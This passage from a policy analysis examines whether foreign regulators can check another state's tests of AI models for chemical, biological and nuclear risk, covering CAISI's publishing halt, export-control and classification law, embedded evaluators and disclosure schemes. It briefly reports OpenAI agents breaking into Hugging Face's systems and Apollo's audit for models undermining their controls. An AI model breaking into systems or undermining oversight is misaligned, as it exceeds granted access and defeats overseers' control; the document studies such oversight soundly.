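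The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also declined to say who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration's later announcements were mostly about a separate agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord.

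Test questions need some secrecy to stay useful, but withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. Disclosing the rules on who may apply, how long a review takes and who decides would reveal little about any test, and state B would need those rules to judge whether the process is sound.

CAISI has published less too. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop issuing public model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in an article Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. It kept evaluating models internally.

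The June *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by the office of Republican Senator Budd, praised CAISI for public reports showing how leading Chinese models compared with American ones. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The pause continued into November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Its director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics could alter or mute the findings, while others thought the change might bring the centre more influence and money.

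These facts would matter to an accreditation assessor because ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to be impartial, and the assessor would want to know whether a political office could change or withhold a result. The centre's legal basis is also weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that no statute sets out its responsibilities. State B would be relying on an institution whose mandate, name and leadership had all changed within about 18 months.

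Publication did not stop altogether. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so either an honest chemist or a would-be attacker might ask them. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

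DualChem is one of the few chemical tests, and it suggests that useful government work on chemistry can be unclassified. However, Scale says it withheld the data so that models could not learn the test.

### Britain, the European Union and others

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, does similar work. The Associated Press reports that the American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

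When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study. It also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The laboratory's Porton Down site specialises in defence against chemical and biological weapons, so its scientists can judge some answers that civilian testers could not. Their help probably improves the tests but also makes them harder to show to foreign assessors. How much of the institute's testing uses classified information is not public.

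In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself. It may do so when the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

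The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. They must have technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI developers and be able to work objectively. The Act's criteria for them do not include a security clearance. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, with one part of the work set aside for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

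Unlike most relying states, the AI Office can therefore demand the model and run its own test instead of auditing state A's. For much of biology and some of chemistry, this could remove the need for a foreign assessor. It would not solve the nuclear problem, because the Act binds developers and gives the AI Office no right to another government's classified questions or answers. The Act also leaves national security to the EU's member states, which are likely to hold any secret knowledge of weapons within the EU.

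Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, among others, also have AI safety institutes, but the American and British institutes have further resources. CAISI, the American one, receives unreleased models with their safeguards removed and can call on weapons specialists elsewhere in government. The British institute has its own link to defence scientists. France and China have nuclear weapons programmes and AI safety bodies, so they could build something comparable, but there is little public evidence of how far either has done so. A state without nuclear weapons would struggle to find anyone who could judge a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, however good its AI testers were.

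### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Private auditors might seem easier for foreigners to join or check, because they handle mainly commercial secrets. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026, gives them a formal role. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

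The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the one-page Accord is not legally binding, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not name the auditors or set detailed technical standards for their work. The Accord's areas for monitoring, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also lists, include biosecurity and chemical threats but not nuclear risk.

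After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for their board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The terms reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) set no conditions on an auditor's nationality or clearance. They also don't require accreditation, so state B would have to judge each auditor for itself.

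OpenAI had already brought in outsiders, announcing agreements on 16 November with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls their staff embedded assessors, though they work for no accreditation body and examine the company's models and safeguards directly. According to the summary of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), safeguards and monitoring. The programme is not designed to test biological, chemical or nuclear capability, though its work on safeguards might touch on weapons.

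Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will study training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats as essential. The same right would be valuable to a foreign assessor, because if state A kept the assessor out of part of a test, the assessor could tell state B which part.

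OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside teams and chooses which employees they may meet. If anyone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

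Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that nobody from the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes researchers who thought the programme fell far short. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such work yet, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that the visitors could ask to meet other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

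A lack of time can limit an audit as seriously as a lack of access. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit then investigated OpenAI, with two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A peer evaluation team that spends a week reviewing a whole accreditation body would have even less time for one evaluator's transcripts.

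Nationality does not seem to be the main barrier to this private work. Apollo was founded in London, and the restrictions that it and OpenAI have described depend on the subject, the security risk and OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could still refuse a foreign assessor, for instance if showing that person a model would require an export licence. If the work moved to a classified system, each outside assessor would also need the government's permission.

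## Which laws would keep a foreign assessor out?

A foreign assessor who wants to watch a weapons-related AI test may have to satisfy both classification law and export control law. Access under classification law depends on clearances and agreements between governments, while export control restrictions depend on the assessor's nationality and the information's subject and destination.

Permission to disclose classified information and permission to export are separate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements*, which bind American companies that do classified work, state that approval to disclose classified information "does not equate with authorization for export". A single visit by a foreign assessor may therefore need approval from two parts of the government.

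Suppose state A is the United States, which publishes most of its rules on classified information and export controls, and an accreditation body in state B wants to send someone to watch a test.

### Clearances and visit requests

The United States has bilateral security agreements with various governments, under which each side protects the other's classified information substantially as the other would. The agreements also limit how the recipient may use the information and whether it may pass any to a third country. The American rules don't list the partner countries because some asked for confidentiality, so the accreditation body in state B might have to ask its own government whether an agreement exists.

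An agreement does not oblige either government to share anything, and it does not authorise any particular release. The United States could sign one with state B and still refuse every request to see a classified AI test without breaching the agreement.

The assessor also cannot apply alone. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.20* (2005), a directive on foreign visitors, allows them access to classified information at the department's and its contractors' sites only if their government or an international organisation officially sponsors them and they have a security assurance, which vouches for their clearance. An older Department of Defense handbook explains that the visit request includes this assurance and lets the host consider what it would be disclosing. Americans who visit classified sites abroad go through a similar process. According to *Outgoing International Visits*, the Defense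 Counterintelligence and Security Agency certifies each traveller's clearance and asks for a separate request for each project or contract.

This system suits officials and defence contractors better than accreditation assessors. A ministry in state B would have to clear the assessor, sponsor the trip and persuade the Americans that accreditation is official business. Global ACI, the worldwide accreditation association, might offer to sponsor the trip as an international organisation, but its members are accreditation bodies, not governments, so the Pentagon would probably not accept it.

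The contractor may disclose to an approved visitor only the specific information that the government authorised for that visit. This is awkward for an audit because an assessor often doesn't know in advance which records will matter. An assessor who noticed an odd score and asked for the transcripts behind it might have to wait for a new authorisation.

Reporting the findings would also be a problem. When an American company shares classified material with a foreign contractor, the contract must forbid the contractor to pass it to any third party without permission or to use it for another purpose, and must say whether the contractor returns or destroys it at the end. The United States would probably ask the same of an assessor. But a peer evaluation report goes to a committee with members from many countries, so either the assessor would have to leave out all classified material or the United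 States would have to approve each reader.

A third government may also have to consent. If some test tasks contained classified information from Britain, an American contractor could not show those tasks to a German assessor without Britain's written consent, even if the US government approved.

The same rules also protect some unclassified information. A contractor may disclose non-public US government information to foreigners only as its contract specifies, and if the contract doesn't mention the subject, it may disclose none. A private evaluator with a classified government contract would therefore need a clause allowing disclosure to foreign assessors before it could show them even the government's unclassified instructions. That clause would be easy to include when the contract is drafted but might be hard to add after a foreign regulator has asked to visit.

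### Four routes for Restricted Data

Restricted Data, the American category for nuclear weapons information, has stricter rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, the government may exchange it with other nations only by the routes in section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, has four:

- **Civil nuclear information.** The United States may share data on subjects such as civilian reactors, reactor safety and the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). It may not share anything on the design or fabrication of weapons.
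- **Defence cooperation.** An ally, or a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs, may receive what it needs for defence planning, training, judging what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons, or building compatible delivery systems. This can include design information.
- **Weapons cooperation.** An ally that has already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons may exchange weapon data with the United States, if it needs the data to improve its own weapons.
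- **Control and verification.** Another nation may receive data that it needs to keep track of fissile material or weapons, to verify a treaty, or to set international standards for classifying such data.

Each route requires a formal agreement for cooperation. Under the U.S. Code, the partner must give guarantees in that agreement about any Restricted Data it receives. For the last three routes, the President must also determine that the sharing will promote security and will not create an unreasonable risk.

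None of the routes mentions audits of a testing laboratory. The third, which Congress opened in July 1958, would not cover a British assessor, even though Britain is an ally with nuclear weapons of its own. The data must be necessary to improve the partner's weapons, and an assessor would need it only to check whether someone marked an AI model's answers correctly.

The defence route is a better fit, and it does not require the partner to have nuclear weapons, so both Britain and Germany could qualify. The two governments could argue that testing how much an AI model adds to an attacker's abilities helps them judge potential enemies. That argument would stretch the wording, which concerns enemies' capabilities "in the employment of atomic weapons", because much AI testing concerns people who do not yet have a weapon.

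The treaty route might be the most useful in the long run. It covers "the verification of a treaty", not only of nuclear arms control treaties, and the other nation does not have to be an ally. If governments agreed a treaty requiring checks on AI testing, the United States could in principle use this route to show a foreign inspector some Restricted Data. An accreditation arrangement between private or semi-public bodies would not count as a treaty.

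Partial declassification would not help much. Officials can move information about the military use of nuclear weapons out of the Restricted Data category and protect it as ordinary defence information. But under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, they still cannot give it to another nation without an agreement under the defence route or the verification route.

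International inspectors get no general exemption either. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on International Inspections of Department of Energy Facilities* bars the Energy Secretary from letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the national security laboratories or the plants that make nuclear weapons until the Secretary certifies to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. Congress would be unlikely to accept easier terms for an accreditation assessor than for the IAEA.

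Since 15 April 2025, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors* has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of nuclear weapons sites. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) lists Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore among the laboratories affected. The Energy Secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress 30 days beforehand that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified information or Restricted Data.

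The ban has exceptions for lawful permanent residents of the United States, for people taking part in IAEA inspections, and for exchanges on nonproliferation under a treaty or another binding agreement. It also does not apply to parts of a site that have no direct connection with the nuclear security agency's work. Otherwise, it applies whatever the subject of the visit, so a Chinese assessor could not enter a restricted part of Livermore to watch a biological test, even if every question in it came from a published textbook.

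### Export control without secrets

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which chiefly cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export to that person's country. Technology can be released through conversation or through "visual or other inspection" that reveals it. A foreign assessor who read a controlled answer key over a grader's shoulder would therefore have received an export, even without taking notes or a copy.

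Letting assessors read sensitive material on site without taking copies may therefore prevent leaks, but it does not avoid export control.

However, the regulations do not treat all information as technology. The term broadly covers what someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Staff qualifications or a log of the hours spent on elicitation would rarely reveal how to make something. The tasks, answer keys and transcripts are the difficult items. Even for these, whether the evaluator needs a licence depends on the particular technology and the visitor's country.

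The EAR does not cover published information. An evaluator could discuss the public chemistry questions in the WMDP benchmark with an assessor from any country, as long as the discussion did not add controlled information. But if the evaluator withholds a question because its spread could help someone do harm, the question may remain under export control and the assessor may need a licence to see it. Publishing the question would remove any such licence requirement, but would also let everyone else see it.

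Another exclusion would help with an audit of routine AI tests, but not of tests in the sensitive domains. Technology released for a "standards-related activity" can fall outside the EAR, and the definition of that activity includes conformity assessment, which covers accreditation. The activity must concern a standard that is published or that its drafters intend to publish, and ISO/IEC 17025 would probably qualify. But apart from some encryption and spacecraft technology, the exclusion covers only technology that is not on the control list or is there solely for anti-terrorism reasons. It does not apply to technology that the United States controls because it could contribute to a chemical or biological weapon.

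The EAR are less strict about encrypted copies. Sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a listed country. Having the encrypted file does not count as receiving the technology. State B's assessor could perhaps keep an encrypted copy of the tasks, but giving the assessor the key would need the same permission as giving them the unencrypted tasks.

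### Military data and the question of nationality

Some weapons-related information falls under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR list of military items includes Category XIV, which covers chemical and biological toxicological agents and associated equipment, according to its title in the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Export controlled materials* explains that the Commerce list covers many human and animal pathogens and toxins, while ITAR applies to biological agents specifically adapted to cause more casualties or damage. Two tasks in one biological test could therefore need permission from different departments.

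Nuclear tests also involve other agencies. The Energy Department controls technology related to producing special nuclear material, under rules known as Part 810, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports related to reactors. Even if a nuclear engineering test contains nothing classified, an evaluator might still have to ask the Energy Department before showing it to a foreigner.

The two main regimes also define nationality differently. Under the EAR, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen as British, according to its *Deemed exports FAQs*. Under ITAR, every citizenship the person has ever held counts. A release of technical data is an export to "all countries in which the foreign person has held or holds citizenship", according to the Code of Federal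 Regulations' *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that permanent residency also counts if the person still has it.

If an assessor grew up in China and later became a German citizen, an evaluator who showed them controlled data would be exporting it to Germany under the EAR. Under ITAR, showing the same person military data would be an export to both Germany and China. An accreditation body that chose its assessors only for their technical skill might not discover this until the paperwork for the visit had begun.

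According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page, the deemed export rules do not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore see controlled technology without the licence that a British visitor might need. But the green card would not provide a security clearance, and an American resident might not be the independent foreign observer that state B wanted.

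American export controls can also apply to information after it leaves the United States. If a British evaluator builds its test tasks with controlled American technology and a German assessor comes to look at them, the release in Britain could be a "deemed reexport" to Germany and need American permission. The EAR make exceptions for an organisation's permanent staff, including some who hold a clearance from the host government. A visiting assessor would not be on the staff, so Britain might have to wait for American permission before showing its own test to an ally.

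### What the AUKUS exemption leaves out

Australia, Britain and the United States have removed many of these barriers among themselves as part of AUKUS, their security partnership. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, companies and government bodies in the three countries can exchange many military items and data without an ITAR licence. The exemption covers national government departments automatically, but other British and Australian organisations must enrol as "Authorized Users". The State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), reports that more than 700 have enrolled.

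A British government regulator could therefore start more easily than an assessor from a British accreditation body that had not enrolled. The exemption can also cover classified transfers, but they must still meet the ordinary rules on classified information.

The exemption is of little use for the most sensitive AI tests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excluded Technology List* removes the Category XIV entries for chemical and biological agents, the technical data directly related to them, and all of Category XVI, which covers nuclear weapons. Some of Category XIV stays eligible, so a British visitor might see certain data on protection against chemical attack without a licence. Even the three closest allies in this field kept weapon agents and nuclear weapons out of their broad exemption for defence trade, which suggests that a wider group of countries would not soon agree on freer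 sharing for AI audits.

The State Department can still license what the exemption excludes. It checked British and Australian licence requests against the excluded list over several months and found that about 18 percent could not have used the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Peer evaluators expect documents at least three months before a visit, so a delay of that length would not matter much. But that average comes from defence trade in general and does not show how the department would treat a request for data on chemical weapons.

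The exemption is also hard to use with international teams. It applies only within the territory of the three countries and excludes any transfer that includes someone outside the approved group. If a peer evaluation team had one British and one German member, the evaluator could not use the exemption to brief them together. A British member could not rely on it to discuss the data at a committee meeting in Paris.

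The US Commerce Department also relaxed its own licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Export License Requirements for Australia and the U.K. Significantly Eased* (2024). A British assessor would have to check whether that change covers the chemical or biological technology in a particular test. Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) reports that Britain created a general licence that lets authorised users send certain military and dual-use goods, software and technology among Britain, Australia and the United States. If Britain hosted the test, an American assessor might benefit from this licence, but a German assessor would not.

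### A British, a German and a Chinese assessor

Suppose that three assessors ask to watch American tests of the same AI model. One is British, one German and one Chinese. Each has held only one citizenship and lives in their own country. The American evaluator's lawyers could go through six questions for each part of the test:

1. Is the information already public? If so, the EAR do not apply, and the lawyers can go to question 5.
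2. Does it include Restricted Data? If so, the visitor's country needs an agreement for cooperation under one of the four routes.
3. Does it include other classified information? If so, the visitor needs a clearance, a government sponsor, a security agreement between the two countries and approval for the specific information.
4. Is any of the technology or technical data under export control? If so, which department controls it, and does the visitor's country need a licence?
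5. Where will the test take place? The ban on entering nuclear weapons sites may apply even if the information is harmless.
6. Do the developer, the owner of the questions and the host government want the visit to go ahead?

The table gives the likely answers for different kinds of material. It assumes that the test takes place outside the nuclear weapons sites.

| Material | British assessor | German assessor | Chinese assessor |
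|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions in any domain | No EAR licence | No EAR licence | No EAR licence |
| Unpublished biology or chemistry on the Commerce list | Possibly a licence, depending on the 2024 changes | Possibly a licence | Probably a licence, with refusal likely |
| Military data on chemical or biological agents | State Department licence, since AUKUS excludes it | State Department licence | Approval very unlikely |
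| Classified biology or chemistry | Sponsored visit and specific approval | Sponsored visit and specific approval, if a security agreement exists | No realistic route |
| Unclassified but controlled nuclear technology | Possibly Energy Department permission | Possibly Energy Department permission | Approval very unlikely |
| Restricted Data on weapon design | Cooperation agreement, most plausibly for defence or a treaty | Cooperation agreement for defence or a treaty | Treaty route only, and only in theory |

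The British and German assessors would have a fair chance of seeing a private evaluator's biology test, because a question about why a laboratory procedure failed may not reveal any controlled technology. The evaluator would still have to check each set of tasks, and might apply for a licence as a precaution.

The law is similar for chemistry, and any of the three assessors could discuss questions from the open literature. But if a test draws on military knowledge of chemical weapons, the British assessor loses most of the benefit of AUKUS and needs a licence, like the German assessor.

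For nuclear risk, a foreign assessor's access depends on the test. The British or German assessor might be able to see OpenAI's unclassified nuclear questions for its deep research tool, with the company's consent and any permission that Part 810 requires. A government test of weapon design would contain Restricted Data, which neither assessor could see without a cooperation agreement between the governments.

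Few of these obstacles are outright bans. The clearest are the rule that Restricted Data may leave only by the four routes and the rule that keeps Chinese citizens out of the nuclear weapons sites, though the second can be waived. In most other cases, an official may grant permission but doesn't have to. The President can decide that an exchange of nuclear information is safe, and a licensing officer can approve an export with conditions. A host government that said the law forbade access would often have chosen not to request permission or not to grant it.

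This matters most for the Chinese assessor, who would nearly always be refused where approval is discretionary. The evaluator could lawfully show the assessor the published questions, and probably the pass marks, the staff's qualifications and a general description of how it grades answers. With these, the assessor could identify a careless laboratory but could not tell whether a careful one had asked the model the right questions.

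## What can a government conclude from a result it cannot inspect?

If state A keeps out all foreign assessors, the regulator in state B still has a report that the model passed. How much that report should reassure the regulator depends mainly on how often the test would have caught a dangerous model, which the regulator cannot learn from the result alone.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the regulator thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before it is tested, and the test clears 90 percent of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, and 810 of the safe ones would pass. The table compares three tests that differ only in their detection rate, the share of dangerous models they catch. All figures are illustrative.

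| Detection rate | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 810 | about 1.2% |
| 60% | 40 | 810 | about 4.7% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The worst of the three tests fails one in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones, so the regulator learns nothing from a pass. Yet state B would receive the same verdict from all three tests.

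In practice, the regulator would not know the detection rate. If it thought rates of 90 percent and 10 percent were equally likely, a pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 5.8 percent. Convincing evidence that the rate was 90 percent would lower it to 1.2 percent. Accreditation is meant to supply that evidence. An assessor who has read the tasks, checked the marking and watched the elicitation has some reason to believe that the evaluator would catch a dangerous model.

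Even a good assessor could not reliably measure how often an AI evaluation detects a dangerous model. A water laboratory can measure its detection rate by testing samples that contain a known amount of a contaminant. AI evaluators have no comparable supply of models whose danger is independently known, so the assessor has to infer the rate from the quality of the evaluators' work.

### What the institutes share

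State B might get some of this evidence from other governments' AI institutes. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now focuses on the science of testing. The United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026.

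The members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but they have not agreed on how to apply this to tests of dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and what to withhold as one of the open questions.

NAAIMES completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests graded by software, often by another language model. Much of its advice is about elicitation, which affects the detection rate. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators try out prompts and settings on one set of questions and keep a separate set, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total, for the final score. It also recommends that they record every setting they tried, note whether the safeguards were on, and keep full logs of the model's answers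 and the grader's decisions.

State B's regulator could turn this advice into questions for state A. The evaluator could say how many settings it tried, or whether it kept a separate final test set, without revealing any tasks.

However, the guidance leaves out much of the work that matters most in the sensitive domains. It does not cover writing new tests, attacking a model's safeguards, making assessments that need specialist knowledge, or running trials of how much a model helps human volunteers. It also does not cover interpreting results, so state B could not use it to check the final judgement.

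The network has run three joint testing exercises. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). The third covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants.

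The third exercise still gives state B a useful example of governments checking test records together. Britain, the EU and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, and staff from five institutes, including Kenya's and South Korea's, analysed the transcripts. They could do so freely because the tasks came from public benchmarks.

The transcripts showed problems that a final score would not have shown. The two models in the cybersecurity tests ran into software faults on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their ability. In the tests on fraud and leaks, two other models acted as graders and disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 percent of the time on average. For most languages, the automated graders were more lenient than the humans.

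### What Britain and the United States published

Britain and the United States have worked together more closely. In April 2024 their institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), agreed to test models jointly and share research and model access. Late that year they tested two models before release, and both tests included a biological part.

The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran separate tests but worked together on the methods and interpretation. The American institute published its scores on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, but the British institute said it was not publishing its biological findings "at this time". A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again published only the American biology results, this time for OpenAI's o1.

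The two institutes probably learned more from each other than the public did, but a third government could not tell whether the British and American results agreed. Agreement would have been valuable because a second pass can lower the estimated risk. In the example above, a pass from a test with a 60 percent detection rate leaves a 4.7 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A pass from a second test of the same quality would lower this to about 2.1 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. The reduction would be much smaller if both tests missed the same dangerous models, for instance because both teams used the same weak prompts.

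The published results also show how strongly a score depends on how the test is run and scored. The American testers gave o1 33 questions on planning the steps needed to copy and combine pieces of DNA. The model did worse than human experts when the testers scored single attempts, but matched them when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. In another part of the test, the model generally scored lower once the testers replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, and some of its wrong answers were off by only one. A regulator who knew only that o1 was "below expert level" would not know how many attempts or which question format that result was based on.

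Both reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe to release. The American institute added that it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. A foreign regulator, which has less information than the testers, should not treat the results as a safety clearance either.

A more recent joint test avoided the sensitive domains. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes published it in July 2026, although the American centre had reportedly been ordered in June to stop publishing model assessments. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved none. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights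 in July, which would let other governments run their own tests.

### Three schemes for deciding what to disclose

State A would need some rule for deciding what to tell state B. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes one for the two institutes with the most to disclose. For each item, they would ask whether it contains a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. The answers lead to three categories:

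- **"No Brainers"** go to the whole network by default. They include standards for evaluation, testing software and lessons on how to run an institute.
- **The "Gray Area"** needs a decision case by case. It includes detailed test methods, and results shared after a model's release.
- **"High Trust" information** stays out of the network, though an institute might share it with a close ally. It includes results from before a model's release and access to unreleased models.

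By default, state B would learn which standards the evaluator was supposed to follow, but not how hard its staff tried to make the model succeed. It might also receive the result only after the model was on sale. This is partly because institutes that cannot compel companies to cooperate depend on their goodwill, and Thurnherr warns that a company might withhold information from an institute that shared too much. State B should therefore ask whether state A is withholding details to protect a weapons secret or a developer's commercial interests.

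The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has a scheme for reporting biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make public the general method, the main findings, the study's limitations and some harmless sample tasks. Trusted networks, which can include government agencies, would also see the full threat model, the detailed methods and an outline of how testers elicited the model's capabilities. Private datasets and details of a model's specific weaknesses would go only to those who need them for a decision, such as the developer or national security officials.

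Many of the experts wanted the details of elicitation to be public, but there was not enough support to put them in the public tier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours its staff spent on elicitation. Hours are a crude measure, but they would help state B spot an evaluator that stopped after a few hours.

Some experts also told the forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model cannot do something, as state A does in its report. If state A is right, the transcripts mostly show the model failing at its tasks and should be less dangerous to share, although the tasks and answer keys may still be hazardous. This is a good reason to show state B more of the evidence when a model passes the safety assessment than when it fails. But if state A normally published details when a model passed, not publishing them would suggest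 that the model had failed.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), that evaluators should be as transparent as possible and withhold only selected items. These include datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, techniques for defeating safeguards, and questions that developers could use to train their models. Instead of releasing a hazardous dataset, the evaluator would describe how it built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could sometimes see the real questions.

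The table shows what each scheme would offer state B.

| What state B wants to know | Thurnherr | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall result | Case by case after release, not by default before | Usually public in summary | Public, with uncertainty and limitations |
| How hard the staff tried | Case by case | Trusted networks, perhaps with hours made public | Settings public, dangerous techniques only for trusted parties |
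| What the tasks are like | Case by case | Harmless examples public, private datasets on a need-to-know basis | A description of how the evaluator built and checked them |
| Whether the evaluator has ties to the developer | No rule | No rule | Public |

The Canadian scheme would help state B most because it treats governments and the network's members as possible recipients of sensitive material. A regulator in a member state could therefore reasonably ask for more than the public version. A state outside the network would have a weaker claim to that material.

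ISED also wants evaluators to publish confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions would probably lie between 74 and 89 percent. This range helps a regulator compare two models, but it does not show whether the questions measure danger, so a precise score on a badly chosen test could still give state B false confidence.

None of the three schemes has a specific rule for transcripts, even though NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep them. This is a serious gap, given what the transcripts revealed in the third joint exercise.

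### Why a host might shade the result

So far in the example, state A has reported honestly, but it may have reasons not to. It may want its companies to sell their models abroad, and a warning would hurt those sales. It might also prefer not to tell its rivals that a model can help with weapons, or might want to use the capability for itself.

Suppose that state A's evaluator detects 90 percent of dangerous models, but officials turn half of its warnings into passes. Of the 1,000 models in the example, 55 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones would pass. A model that passed would have a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.2 percent if officials had left the warnings alone, even though the laboratory's technical work was just as good. Both technical skill and the impartiality that ISO/IEC 17025 requires therefore matter to state B.

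A host can also have reasons to exaggerate a model's risks. It might want to keep a foreign competitor out of the market, justify export controls or win a larger budget for its institute. With an honest evaluator of the same quality, half of the models that failed would be dangerous. If officials also failed half of the foreign models that had passed, only about 16 percent of the failed models would be dangerous.

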